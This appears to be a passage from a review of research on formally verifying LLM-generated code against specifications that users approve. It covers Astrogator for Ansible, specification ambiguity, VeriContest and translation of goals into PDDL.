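Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, because nobody else knows what the user wants. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. Its specifications look like English but have an exact meaning, so that a user who cannot program can read and approve them.

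One of their examples shows why this is necessary. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the remote computer, from the computer running Ansible to the remote one, or the reverse. The researchers meant the first, but all six models they tried copied the file from the computer running Ansible. A formal statement such as `copy file from remote "/path/a" to remote "/path/b"` makes the choice visible before any code runs.

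The statement must not require knowledge that the user lacks. For instance, the Python library numpy has the package name `python3-numpy` on Debian Linux. A user could approve the wrong name without noticing, so the statement uses just `numpy`, and Astrogator looks up the package name in a database that users must also trust.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well it checks programs against formal statements. The paper does not address how to produce those statements from the user's request, a step where a model could introduce a mistake.

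Even an approved statement leaves details open. "Create a file" does not specify who owns the file or who may read it. Astrogator can list how a program fills in these details so that the user can approve them, but the evaluation did not include this step and accepted any program that satisfied the statement.

It is also unclear how well this approach would work for general software. Ansible tasks are short, and their vocabulary of files, users and packages is familiar to the people who request them. In VeriContest, the median specification is 26 lines long and the median program 33, so reading the specification instead of the program saves little time. The specification may also be harder to read, since it consists of logical conditions. Even the expert reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not convert.

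### Whether the gap can close

No proof can establish that a specification captures an intention, because a proof connects formal statements and an intention is not one. Councilman and colleagues describe the intention as a set of acceptable programs whose membership no algorithm can test. Better provers would not remove this limit. A verified translator from English would not remove it either, because English sentences can have several meanings.

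The size of the gap varies widely. If the task is to rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, the old program can serve as the specification, but the new version will inherit its bugs. A specification of sorting is short, and thousands of people have used it. A company's rule for calculating refunds may have one author and no other readers, so an error in it could last for years.

Translation errors should also become rarer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 belong to the same generation but differ widely in this skill on VeriContest, which suggests that models can still improve at it. Testing on wrong answers and asking users about ambiguous requests catch different mistakes, so using both should help more than either alone.

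Some requests have no faithful translation into the chosen language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tests models on 90 goals written by a company's employees, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL. The researchers balanced the set, with 45 goals that PDDL can express and 45 that it cannot, so the split does not show how common inexpressible goals are. When PDDL cannot express a goal, the model should tell the user, since a planner given the nearest expressible goal would solve a different problem.

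In other cases, the user has not yet decided what the program should do. "Return the largest number in a list" does not specify what should happen when the list is empty. A programmer who writes the full postcondition in Dafny soon discovers the omission, because the result must be in the list and the proof fails when the list is empty. The user then has to choose between adding a precondition that excludes empty lists and specifying what to return for them.
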